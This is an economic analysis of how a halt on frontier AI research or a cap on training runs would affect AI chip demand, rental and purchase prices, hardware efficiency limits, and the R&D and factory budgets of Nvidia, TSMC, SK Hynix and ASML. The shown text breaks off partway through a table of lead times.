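Transistors can still improve a good deal before they reach physical limits. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) estimated the energy a chip needs to switch transistors and send signals along its wires. It put the maximum for today's type of chip at 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, roughly 200 times the efficiency of processors at the time. By Nvidia's specifications, Blackwell Ultra performs about 11 trillion per joule at full power, less than 1/400 of that maximum. This gap is probably larger than the study's 200-fold gap because the study had to convert the speeds of older chips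 to 4-bit arithmetic.

If efficiency kept improving by 30% a year, it would take 20 years to reach the 200-fold limit, and at 49% a year it would take 13, so the limit would not stop progress during a halt of ten years or less. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* uses the same 200-fold estimate and adds that new kinds of chips might improve efficiency about a millionfold as they approached Landauer's limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing a bit.

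Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* is less encouraging. It assumes that transistors can't shrink below about 0.7 nm, and concludes that current types of GPU will peak at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ ordinary 32-bit operations per second. It predicts that improvement will become much harder around the mid-2030s. Rubin already does 1.3 × 10¹⁴, although it needs two dies to do so. But Nvidia no longer designs for 32-bit speed, so Rubin's place in that range is a poor guide to how much faster AI chips can become.

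None of these studies estimates what better transistors would cost. New manufacturing processes could become too expensive for anyone to develop long before transistors reach their physical limits.

### What each source depends on

The sources of gain differ in who has a reason to pay for more of them.

| Source | What sustains further gains | Room left |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller transistors | Demand for leading-edge logic of all kinds | Large physically, but each node brings less |
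| Smaller number formats | AI research | At most two halvings below 4 bits |
| Larger instructions | AI research | About a tenth of the energy for arithmetic |
| Sparsity | AI research | A factor of 2 if accuracy holds up |
| HBM | Mostly AI demand, on top of general memory technology | Large, but costs have been rising |
| Packaging and fast links | Mostly AI demand | Considerable, including stacking processor dies |
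| More dies per package | Neither: buyers simply pay for more silicon | Little gain per dollar |
| Better software for existing chips | Neither: it needs no new chips | Large soon after launch |

Companies that make phones and PCs also buy leading-edge logic, so they have a reason to pay for smaller transistors, but much less reason to pay for 4-bit matrix units. Nvidia's 2012 chip did its AI arithmetic in 32 bits because Nvidia had designed it for graphics and scientific computing. Large language models drive the newer designs, according to Dally, who described their growth in Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law* as "setting the pace for us in the hardware industry".

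HBM is also becoming more specialized. With the newest generation, memory makers are starting to customize the bottom die of each stack for a particular accelerator. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* describes memory makers as turning from commodity suppliers into design partners. If orders for an accelerator collapse, the dies customized for it are not much use to other buyers.

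AI-specific progress does not necessarily need anything like today's AI spending. Nvidia added 16-bit arithmetic for neural networks around 2015 and tensor cores in 2017, when games were still its largest business. It only had to expect that AI would become a market worth serving. Dally estimates that designing a new GPU takes about 3,000 person-years, which a company with a healthy inference business could still afford after losing its training customers.

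Software would also keep improving during a halt. Nvidia's engineers made the H100 2.5 to 3 times as fast on standard AI benchmarks within six months of its first results, without changing the hardware. Companies serving existing models would have a strong incentive to keep doing such work. These speedups don't count as gains in price-performance, but they would make the chips in place at the end of a halt more useful.

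If a halt stopped all AI-specific work and transistors kept improving at their past rate, Dally's figures would imply a gain of about 10% a year in performance per chip. Transistor density grew by about 22% a year over the same decade, which is a reasonable upper estimate if designers found good uses for all the extra transistors. Both rates are below the 30% baseline, and neither accounts for any rise in the price of a finished wafer. Both also depend on foundries developing new process nodes as quickly without AI orders as with them.

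## How much chip demand a halt would remove

Frontier AI developers set off the boom in AI chips, but they probably use less than half of the world's AI computing. Much of their share serves customers, and most proposals for a halt would let that continue. A halt would therefore directly reduce chip use only modestly, but it could reduce chip orders much more, because chip companies earn money when customers add chips, not when they use the ones they have.

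### The frontier labs' share

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five labs at the end of 2025. Its unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the peak 8-bit speed of one Nvidia H100.

| Lab | Median estimate (million H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
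| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |
| Sum of medians | 6.13 | |

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100e were running worldwide at the time, so the five labs used about 38%. The world total is a guess based on the around 20 million H100e that chip companies had sold by then, and it assumes that chips start running one quarter after they are sold. If they take two quarters, only 12 million were running and the labs' share was 51%.

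The estimates for the labs vary in quality. The one for OpenAI is the best, because the company disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted that power into a number of chips using the mix of GPUs that Nvidia was selling. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) also gives a second estimate, based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion. That estimate is 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million in the table. The figure for Anthropic starts from a memo in which OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity for investors, and OpenAI is a rival, not a neutral source. For Google and Meta, Epoch AI had to guess how each parent company divides its chips between its frontier lab and everything else.

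The other 10 million H100e probably run smaller developers' models, open-weight models that anyone can download, image and video generators, biology software and recommender systems. The large neural networks that choose posts for an Instagram feed used about half of Meta's AI computing in mid-2025, according to outside estimates. A halt to frontier training would not affect most of this work.

The labs' share of AI computing power is rising, though. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. In a simple illustration by Epoch AI, the top two labs start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and grow a third faster than the total, so they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. On that path, a halt in 2030 would remove far more demand than a halt now.

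### What each kind of halt would free

A full research halt would free only the compute that the labs use for R&D, meaning experiments and training. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025. If all five labs did the same, R&D used about 3.1 million H100e, or 19% of the world's operating stock.

R&D may take more than half of the labs' computing. Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic in 2025 are $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for inference, which puts R&D at 60%. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. If R&D took two-thirds of the computing at all five labs, a full research halt would free 26% of the world's stock, or 34% if only 12 million H100e were running.

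A run cap frees much less, because most R&D compute goes to experiments, synthetic data and models that developers never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the cost of three companies' final runs from the size of the models they released, and compares it with each company's total R&D compute spending. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of the total at OpenAI in 2024, and for 22.6% and 12.3% at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai over roughly the following year.

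At those rates, final training runs at the five labs use between 2% and 4% of the world's AI computing. A cap on the size of training runs would free less than that, since developers could use the chips for smaller runs and experiments.

Reinforcement learning makes R&D hard to separate from inference. A model attempts a task many times, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, even though the purpose is training. For this reason, Denain and Wu assume that chips reach a lower share of their peak speed in reinforcement learning than in pretraining.

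AI companies' own use of their models raises a similar problem. OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling about every month, according to an October 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. All of that computing is technically inference, but a full research halt would end much of it because the agents are helping with AI research. A government enforcing such a halt would have to classify computing by its purpose, which is harder to check than the kind of calculation a chip is doing.

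The overlap does make it easier to reassign chips when a halt begins. Anthropic already schedules training around the hours when customers are busiest, according to a source quoted in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Companies can also rent chips to each other. In 2026 SpaceX's AI business agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100e.

### Why orders fall further than use

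Suppose that without a halt, the stock of AI chips would have tripled over the next year. Buyers would then have ordered new chips equal to twice the stock at the start of that year.

Suppose a full research halt frees the 19% of chips that labs were using for R&D, and their owners put them to other work. The other uses occupied 81% of the stock, so if they double in a year, they need 1.62 times the existing stock. Buyers then order only 0.62 times the existing stock. That is 69% less than they would have ordered without the halt, although the halt directly affected only 19% of the chips in use.

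The same calculation works for other numbers:

orders without a halt = G − 1

orders with a halt = g × (1 − r) − 1

*G* is the factor by which the whole stock would have grown in a year, *g* is the factor by which the other uses grow, and *r* is the share of the stock used for R&D. The calculation assumes that every R&D chip can do other work, no chips were idle beforehand, nobody retires old chips, and buyers order only what they need that year. It measures chips by peak speed, not cost.

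Of the 69% drop in orders, 40 percentage points come from assuming that the other uses slow from tripling to doubling. If they keep tripling, orders fall by only 29%. A research halt would not slow these uses directly, so justifying the 69% figure requires a separate argument that growth in inference depends on new models.

The table shows the change in first-year orders, compared with a year in which the stock triples.

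| R&D share of the stock | Other uses grow 1.5× | 2× | 3× | 4× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | −89% | −69% | −29% | +12% |
| 26% | −94% | −76% | −38% | −1% |
| 34% | −100% | −84% | −51% | −18% |

Growth in the other uses matters more than the R&D share. Orders would match the no-halt level in the first row if the other uses grew 3.7-fold. Even a run cap that eliminated final training runs would cut orders by only 3% to 6% if everything else tripled.

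Tripling may be too high an estimate of annual growth without a halt. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's total 8-bit computing grew 2.6-fold over the latest year. At that rate, the drop in chip demand in the central case would be 61% instead of 69%. At 3.3-fold, Epoch AI's average since 2022, it would be 73%. Replacing old chips would make the drop slightly smaller, because owners have to do so with or without a halt. If they retired a tenth of the stock each year, the 69% drop would become 66%.

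These percentages compare orders with what the industry would otherwise have sold, not with what it sold the year before. If the stock tripled in the year before the halt, buyers added two-thirds (0.67) of the present stock that year. Orders of 0.62 would be only 7% lower, though chip companies had expected sales to triple. If performance per dollar rose by 30%, buyers would spend nearly 30% less than the year before.

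Buyers could also reassign the spare R&D chips only once, so if the other uses doubled again in the second year, orders would rise to 1.62. That is 73% below the 6 that orders would have reached without a halt, but well above anything the industry had sold before the halt. A full research halt could therefore leave chip companies with a large and growing AI business, as long as inference keeps doubling.

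### The case that inference keeps growing

Demand for inference was growing faster than supply in 2026. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens per second the world's Blackwell GPUs could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, then the most capable open-weight model on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI calculated how long the chips would spend on arithmetic and on moving data, then corrected the results against real benchmark runs. It expects this capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens that Google and other providers process has been growing about tenfold a year.

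The comparison is rough because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind those tokens are, and a tenfold rise in tokens from small models might need few extra chips. Capacity also depends heavily on the length of each request. The Blackwell GPUs could produce about 20 billion output tokens per second for short requests but only 500 million for very long ones. Epoch AI puts possible demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second. So there was more than enough capacity for short requests, but a shortage was plausible for the long ones that agents make.

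Agents now account for much of AI inference. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long, multi-step tasks dominate inference at AI providers, and that spending on OpenAI's business agents overtook spending on ChatGPT in April 2026. These tasks use many tokens. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compiled about 21,000 posted prices for AI models and adjusted them for quality. The adjusted price roughly halved each year, but the cost of completing a task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens per task.

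Many people also do not yet use AI every day. In a 2025 survey, only about 47% of software developers did, and programmers are among the heaviest users. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. If every developer who used AI daily used it as intensively as staff at Apple or Meta, their use alone would account for Epoch AI's whole range of 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second.

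Anthropic's revenue reached $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 12 times as much as a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much as they had a year before (a net revenue retention of about 900%). Serving customers is also profitable. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.3 billion and spent less than $3 billion on compute to serve them.

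Anthropic would have a lot of spare computing at the start of a full research halt. If R&D was taking two-thirds of its chips, it could triple the inference it sells without renting any more. But its revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, and at that pace it would triple in about nine months. If its need for chips grew at the same rate, the company would need more of them before the first year was over.

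The company might begin by giving up the chips it rents at the highest prices. It spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on computing under short-term contracts, at much higher prices than it pays under multi-year ones. Its cloud suppliers could then rent those chips to other customers, and meet some of the growth in those customers' demand without ordering more.

However, more inference doesn't require proportionally more chips. In the year when peak 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold. If the old chips performed as before, the new ones added 3.6 times the original inference capacity but only 1.6 times the original peak computing capacity. Each new H100e could therefore do more than twice as much agentic work as an old one.

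This means inference would do less to sustain chip orders. The central case's figure of 0.62 for extra chips is based on a new H100e doing no more work than an old one. If it does 2.25 times as much, 0.27 is enough, and orders fall by 86% instead of 69%. That is an extreme case, because recommender systems and other uses may not gain as much as agents do. Cheaper inference may also attract more use, as Axios argues it has so far, with total spending still rising as efficiency improves.

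### The case that spending depends on better models

Most of the growth in demand came while models were improving quickly. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, as demand for coding and other agentic work increased sharply. Nobody has established how much of that growth came from customers learning to use existing models, which would continue during a halt, and how much came from models becoming able to do jobs that earlier ones could not, which would stop.

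Zhu's finding about tokens has the same weakness as evidence for continued growth. Token use per task rose because developers released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. After a halt, customers could still give existing models longer tasks or run more of them in parallel, but they would not get another type of model that uses far more tokens.

The slowdown in Anthropic's revenue growth in the third quarter, after growth of about 144% in the second, is weak evidence of how a halt would affect total demand. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes much of the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with OpenAI's, though he also mentions a possible seasonal dip. Customers who were disappointed with Claude could switch to a better model elsewhere, which they could not do if a halt froze every lab's models at once.

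The investment plans are stronger evidence. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports a June 2026 finding that capital expenditure at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. A company that spends more than it takes in has to draw on savings or raise money from investors, who invest based on the demand they expect as well as current demand.

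Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, or 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Binding contracts would delay some of the fall in orders, but the company signed them expecting to sell much more than it does now. A full research halt would forbid what Mowshowitz reads as Anthropic's core business plan, which is to use AI to speed up the development of better AI. He reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this.

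Chip orders could fall far below the level needed to triple the stock even if investors only stopped increasing their spending. If chips improved by 30% in performance per dollar, buyers would get new chips equal to 0.87 of the starting stock, up from 0.67 the year before but 57% less than if the stock had tripled. If the R&D chips were also reassigned, there would still be enough computing for the other uses to grow 2.3-fold.

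The central case, in which those uses double, is roughly what to expect if investors became cautious but customers kept buying. It seems more likely than a year of uninterrupted tripling, because so much current spending is a bet on future models. Doubling may be too low for the first year, when providers would still be working through unmet demand, and too high for the third or fourth, when most customers would have found what the existing models can do for them. Under a run cap, research would keep improving the models, and investors would have much less reason to change their plans.

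In a general AI downturn, the reassigned chips would be a serious problem for the industry. If R&D chips make up 19% of the stock, reassigning them would let other uses grow by 24% in a year without any additional chips. If growth were slower than that, the only orders would come from owners replacing old chips, buyers with contracts they couldn't cancel, and companies that wanted newer chips with lower running costs.

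## What falling orders do to chip prices first

When orders fall, chip companies can make fewer chips, charge less for them, or both. A price cut immediately gives buyers the same performance for less money. So a halt could make computing cheaper at first, even if it also slowed the development of better chips.

### The margin arithmetic

How far prices could fall depends mainly on gross margin, the share of a company's revenue left after paying for what it sold. For a single chip:

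price = unit cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

| Gross margin | Price | Performance per dollar, relative to a 75% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 4 × unit cost | 1× |
| 65% | 2.9 × unit cost | 1.4× |
| 50% | 2 × unit cost | 2× |
| 0% | unit cost | 4× |

Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended in October 2026, so it is in the first row. Its margin was about 65% in the year to January 2022, before the AI boom.

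A fall in gross margin from 75% to 50% would double performance per dollar. That equals about 1.7 years of progress at Epoch AI's recent rate, or 2.6 years at the baseline of 30% a year. This can happen only once, because a second doubling would mean selling chips at cost and leave no money for research.

Nvidia could afford to halve its prices, which would give the first doubling in performance per dollar. In the October quarter, it had revenue of $115.8 billion and spent about $29 billion on the goods it sold and $9.2 billion on operating expenses, which include research. If it had sold half as much at half the price, with the same unit costs and operating expenses, its revenue would have been about $29 billion. Its operating profit would have been about $5 billion, instead of the $77.5 billion it actually made.

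A lower margin can come from higher costs rather than lower prices. Nvidia expects a margin of 71% to 72% in its next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). A price cut of about 12% would explain that margin, but so would a 13% rise in costs with no price cut. Because memory has become so expensive, higher costs are at least as likely as a price cut.

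### How much scarcity has raised prices

Rental prices respond to scarcity faster than purchase prices do. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated the year's rise in the price of a GPU-hour at about 30%, and thought demand from OpenAI and Anthropic was the most likely cause. For someone renting chips, a rise of that size cancels a year of improvement in performance per dollar at the baseline rate.

Cheaper AI services don't imply cheaper chips. Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that GPU rents rose over the year, while cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic made token prices plunge.

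The price gap between short and long rental contracts gives a rough measure of the scarcity premium. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that data-center companies earned about $40 million per megawatt a year on contracts of three to six months, and $9.7 million to $18.7 million on five-year contracts. Building the capacity costs $8.6 million to $11.4 million per megawatt a year when spread over five years. So the cheapest long contracts roughly cover construction, and customers who need chips right away pay two to four times as much as those who commit for five years.

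According to SemiAnalysis, a megawatt powers about 480 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs. That puts the short contracts at roughly $9.50 an hour per GPU and the five-year ones at $2.30 to $4.50. The short-term price could therefore fall by more than half without chip owners losing money on their hardware.

Used chips have become more expensive too, although one would normally expect a chip to lose value as it ages. Barkr, which tracks resale prices, compares each GPU model's price with that same model's earlier prices, so newer models entering the market don't affect its index. The index rose 18% between July 2024 and March 2026, when it reached a record.

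Memory prices have risen much further. At the start of 2026, contract prices for two common kinds of memory were heading for about four times (LPDDR5) and five times (DDR5) their level a year earlier, according to SemiAnalysis. Server makers then raised the prices of AI servers by more than their own costs had risen. Some data-center operators responded by delaying or abandoning purchases, which made rental capacity even scarcer.

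These price rises add to one another. Nvidia pays the memory makers' margins as part of its costs, and server makers and cloud companies add their own margins. If demand for AI chips fell, each of these companies would have room to cut its prices.

Nvidia would decide how much of a memory price cut to pass on to GPU buyers. If the price of the high-bandwidth memory in a B200 halved, the chip's $6,400 production cost would fall by $1,450. Nvidia could keep the same percentage margin and cut the GPU's price by 23%, or cut the price by only $1,450, which is less than 5%.

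### Rents began to fall in November

Late in 2026, fairly small amounts of spare capacity lowered some rents. SpaceX cut its price for small groups of Blackwell GPUs from about $15 an hour each to between $10 and $12, as SpaceX资讯 reported in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (2026). Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX offered them to new customers for early 2027 at about $5 an hour each, 23% below the going rate.

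The data company Ornn's index of completed deals also fell. By late November, the rent for an H200 was 16% below its high earlier that month, and the rent for a B300 was 24% below its October high. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that AI startups were quietly trying to sublet servers they had rented.

In EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026), Elon Musk says that groups of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper to rent while some large, tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive, so the market as a whole had not collapsed. Musk has a financial interest because SpaceX rents out GPUs, but the claim is plausible because small groups of GPUs can't easily replace a large cluster. A full research halt would probably reverse this pattern, since frontier training is a main use of the largest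 clusters.

### Google's and Amazon's cheaper chips

Some buyers already avoid most of Nvidia's margin. By Epoch AI's measure, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e buys 5.9 times as much computing as a dollar spent on Nvidia's H100, compared with 4.4 times for Amazon's Trainium2 and only 2.3 times for Nvidia's GB300. But Epoch AI warns that this comparison favors Google's and Amazon's chips, because the prices it uses include Nvidia's margin but no margin for Google or Amazon.

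Nvidia's margin is large enough to explain the whole gap between the GB300 and the v6e. The GB300 scores 2.3 partly because its 4-bit arithmetic is unusually fast. At 8 bits it would score about 1.5, and the v6e would offer 3.9 times as much computing per dollar. At a 75% margin, Nvidia charges 4 times its costs, so pricing the GB300 at cost would raise its 8-bit score to 6.0, almost the same as the v6e's 5.9.

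Google saves money because it doesn't pay Nvidia's margin. For an outside customer, the gap comes mostly from Epoch AI's method, since Google would want a margin too. If Google charged four times what it pays for a v6e, the customer would get no more computing per dollar than from a GB300. This comparison is rough, because it applies Nvidia's company-wide margin to a single chip and leaves Broadcom's margin in Google's costs.

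Google has recently started selling TPUs to other companies. In a slump, it could undercut Nvidia by a wide margin and still make a profit.

### What happened when cryptocurrency miners stopped buying

GPU makers have suddenly lost a large group of customers before. Until September 2022, people could earn the cryptocurrency Ethereum by running calculations on gaming GPUs, and they bought large numbers of GPUs when Ethereum's price was high.

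Ethereum lost about 90% of its value during 2018. Early that year, shops sold some mid-range Nvidia cards for close to twice their list price, but by late summer those cards were back near list price. The same cards therefore offered nearly double the performance per dollar after about half a year.

The second fall was larger. In May 2021 German shops were charging about three times the list price for Nvidia's newest gaming cards, according to the hardware site 3DCenter. By the middle of 2022 the cards sold for roughly the list price, so a euro bought about three times as much performance. Miners had helped push prices up, but so had the pandemic, which raised demand from gamers and disrupted supply. Ethereum then switched to a system that needs no mining, and demand from its miners disappeared for good.

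Nvidia's own prices fell much less than shop prices. Its gross margin dropped from 65.5% to 43.5% in one quarter of 2022, mainly because it took a charge of about $1.3 billion, mostly for stock it no longer expected to sell. Without that charge, the margin would have been about 63%. Shops and resellers had collected most of the scarcity premium, so they bore most of the loss when it disappeared.

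In both slumps Nvidia also held back supply. In late 2018 it stopped shipping mid-range cards for about a quarter so that shops could sell the stock they had. Its gaming revenue that quarter was 45% lower than a year earlier. In 2022 it shipped fewer cards than shops were selling, and its gaming revenue fell by about half.

Nvidia did not price its next generation for a weak market either. The RTX 4080 came out in November 2022 at $1,199, 72% more than the RTX 3080 had cost at launch two years earlier, and was about 50% faster in demanding games. Although the slump made old cards cheap, the RTX 4080 offered less performance per dollar than the RTX 3080 at list prices.

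This precedent suggests that rents and resale prices would probably fall quickly in a halt. It gives less reason to expect Nvidia to halve its own prices. But Nvidia now collects more of the scarcity premium itself than it did then, with a margin about ten percentage points higher than before the boom. Returning to the old margin would raise performance per dollar by about 40%, which seems a more realistic guess for a full research halt than a doubling.

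### What would limit the cuts

Losing customers doesn't automatically give a dominant company a reason to cut its prices. In the textbook model, a company with little competition charges the most profitable price when:

gross margin = 1 ÷ price elasticity of demand

Elasticity is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. In the model, unit cost equals the cost of making one more chip, so a 75% margin corresponds to an elasticity of 1.33 and a 50% margin to an elasticity of 2. If half the buyers left and the rest were just as sensitive to price as before, Nvidia would maximize its profit by keeping the same price and selling half as many chips.

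The remaining buyers would probably be more sensitive to price, though. A lab racing to train the best model will pay very high prices to get chips early, while a company selling tokens in a price war has to keep its costs down. Nvidia would also face more pressure from Google, AMD and sellers of used chips. The model fits best when a company can make as many chips as it likes. During a shortage, limited supply also keeps prices up, and a halt that ended the shortage would remove that effect.

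Long contracts would delay the cuts. According to SemiAnalysis, AI labs rent most of their largest clusters for four or five years, and some customers have renewed leases on H100s through 2028. These renters would keep paying the old rates unless they could renegotiate. New customers, mostly smaller companies, would benefit first.

Nvidia's contracts with its own suppliers would add pressure to cut prices. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, according to secwatch.observer. At the October quarter's rate, that would cover the cost of the goods it sells for more than three years. If Nvidia couldn't cancel or postpone those commitments, it would have to keep taking deliveries after its customers stopped ordering. It could then discount the chips or write them off, as it did with some of its stock in 2022.

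Demand for inference would keep prices from falling too far. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) cites analysts at Alpine Macro who argue that companies serving models can use a larger number of old chips in place of the newest ones. They point out that Google still runs seven- and eight-year-old TPUs at full capacity. In a general AI downturn, demand for inference would weaken too, and prices could fall much further. Under a run cap, sellers would have little reason to offer discounts.

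### Cheaper early, slower later

Suppose price-performance would have grown by 30% a year without a halt. With a halt, prices fall at once and stay low, but chips improve more slowly because chipmakers have less money and less reason to develop new ones. The table shows how long computing would remain cheaper than without the halt. The growth rates are only examples.

| Growth per year during the halt | After a one-time gain of 1.4× | After a one-time gain of 2× |
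|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.2 years | 8.7 years |
| 15% | 2.7 years | 5.7 years |
| 10% | 2.0 years | 4.1 years |

Logan and RobertM, who argued about this on LessWrong, could thus both be right at different times. A dollar might buy more computing than anyone had expected two years into a halt, as Logan's view suggests, and still buy much less after ten years than it would have without the halt, as RobertM's suggests.

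The early discount would also add less to a hardware overhang than the table suggests, because it depends on demand staying low. When the halt ended, developers would all want chips at once, and sellers could raise their margins again. Gaming cards went through the same cycle, selling near list price in 2019 and for three times as much in 2021. A developer would benefit from the low prices only if it had bought chips during the halt or could rent from a cloud company that had. Developers who waited until the end would be competing for chips that had improved more slowly, and the discount might already be gone.

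## How orders become research and factories, and how long it takes

A fall in AI spending can slow chip improvement only after several companies have changed their budgets. Hyperscalers are the largest buyers, accounting for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $115.8 billion in revenue in the October 2026 quarter, according to secwatch.observer. Nvidia, its suppliers TSMC and SK Hynix, and ASML, which sells machines to both suppliers, each set their own budgets for research and development (R&D) and for capital expenditure, mainly factories and machines.

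| Company, 2025 | Revenue ($ billion) | R&D ($ billion) | Capital expenditure ($ billion) | R&D as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (year to January 2026) | 216 | 18.5 | 6.0 | 8.6% |
| TSMC | 122 | 7.9 | 40.9 | 6.5% |
| SK Hynix | 68 | 4.7 | 21 | 6.9% |
| ASML | 37 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 14.4% |

The amounts for TSMC, SK Hynix and ASML use average 2025 exchange rates. SK Hynix's spending figure comes from Akrostec's *Catalyst Event* (2026), which summarizes the company's annual filing.

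TSMC and SK Hynix spend about five times as much on factories and machines (capital expenditure) as on research. If they cut capital expenditure, they would make fewer chips, but not necessarily worse ones. Nvidia and ASML spend about three times as much on research as on capital expenditure, so deep cuts at those companies would mainly affect how good future chips are.

### Research grows more slowly than sales

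Since 2022 all four companies have raised their R&D spending, but by less than their revenue grew.

| Company | Revenue, 2022 to 2025 | R&D, 2022 to 2025 | Revenue growth in 2025 | R&D growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 8.0× | 2.5× | 65% | 43% |
| TSMC | 1.7× | 1.5× | 32% | 21% |
| SK Hynix | 2.2× | 1.4× | 47% | 35% |
| ASML | 1.5× | 1.4× | 16% | 9% |

In 2025, R&D spending grew between 59% and 75% as fast as revenue at Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and SK Hynix. The growth rates are calculated from Nvidia's accounts (2026), TSMC's annual report, ASML's *Financial performance* and, for SK Hynix, The Korea Times (2026).

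Most of the money from the AI boom is not spent on research and development (R&D). Over the two years to January 2026, Nvidia's revenue rose by $155 billion and its R&D spending by $9.8 billion, or about six cents for each extra dollar of revenue. In the second of those years, it spent $17.5 billion on stakes in private companies, almost as much as it spent on R&D. In the October 2026 quarter, it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, three times its total operating expenses.

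The same has happened at SK Hynix. Its R&D spending nearly doubled in the first half of 2026, to 6.0 trillion won (권 2026, *SK하이닉스, 상반기 설비투자 18.3조·연구개발 6조...반도체 투자 가속*). But its revenue in the third quarter alone was 104.6 trillion won, more than in all of 2025, and 80% of that was operating profit (Nam 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*).

These figures partly support Logan's side of the LessWrong dispute, since the companies could lose a great deal of revenue and still afford their present research. RobertM's side depends on incentives, since a company that can afford to develop a chip won't do it unless it expects customers. The table is compatible with both because sales and expected sales rose together. Data from years of growth also can't show whether companies cut research as readily as they expand it.

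By a rough calculation, a halt would cut Nvidia's research budget much more than TSMC's. In the central case for a full research halt, chip orders fall 69% below what they would have been. Data-center products bring in 93% of Nvidia's revenue, so it would lose about 64% of its expected revenue. AI accelerators made up a high-teens percentage of TSMC's revenue in 2025, according to SemiWiki, so TSMC would lose about 12%. In 2025, R&D spending grew roughly two-thirds as fast as revenue. If it fell in the same proportion, Nvidia's research budget would end up 43% below plan and TSMC's 8% below. The figure for TSMC is probably too low now, because AI's share of its sales has grown and AI servers also need processors and networking chips.

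Memory and packaging depend more on AI chip orders than transistor manufacturing does. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that the four leading US designers of AI chips took nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory in the second half of 2025 and 80% to 85% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging, but only about 11% of leading-edge logic wafers.

### How long each stage takes

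Nvidia first named Rubin in public in June 2024. More than two years later, in the October 2026 quarter, Rubin brought in $20 billion, according to Shilov (2026), *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. The engineers must have started before the announcement, so about three years is a reasonable estimate for designing an accelerator and bringing it to market.

A new factory takes about as long. In August 2026 SK Hynix's board approved a 35.2 trillion won memory factory called Y2. Construction should start in July 2027, and the first clean room should open in June 2029, after which the company can finish installing machines. TSMC is faster, having announced in October 2026 an additional 3 nm factory in Tainan, Taiwan, for volume production in the first half of 2028. It can add some capacity even faster by converting 5 nm machines to make 3 nm chips.

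Process nodes take longer to develop. TSMC began research on its 2 nm node in 2019 and started volume production in late 2025. It normally works on several nodes at once, so a new one arrives about every three years (3 nm in 2022, 2 nm in 2025 and A14 planned for 2028).

New lithography takes the longest. The latest kind, High-NA, uses optics that collect light over a wider angle, so it can print finer lines. ASML committed to developing it in 2016, and recorded sales of only two machines in 2024 and four in 2025. Each costs about €350 million, compared with €170 million to €200 million for an ordinary extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machine, according to heise's *Lithography systems*. TSMC plans to adopt High-NA from 2030, which would be 14 years after ASML's commitment.

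The last column of the next table assumes that a company stopped funding new projects in January 2027 but finished those well under way.

| Stage | Typical time | When a cut would first show |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator design | About 3 years | Around 2030 |
| New factory | 1.5 to 3 years from the decision | 2028 to 2030, as fewer chips |
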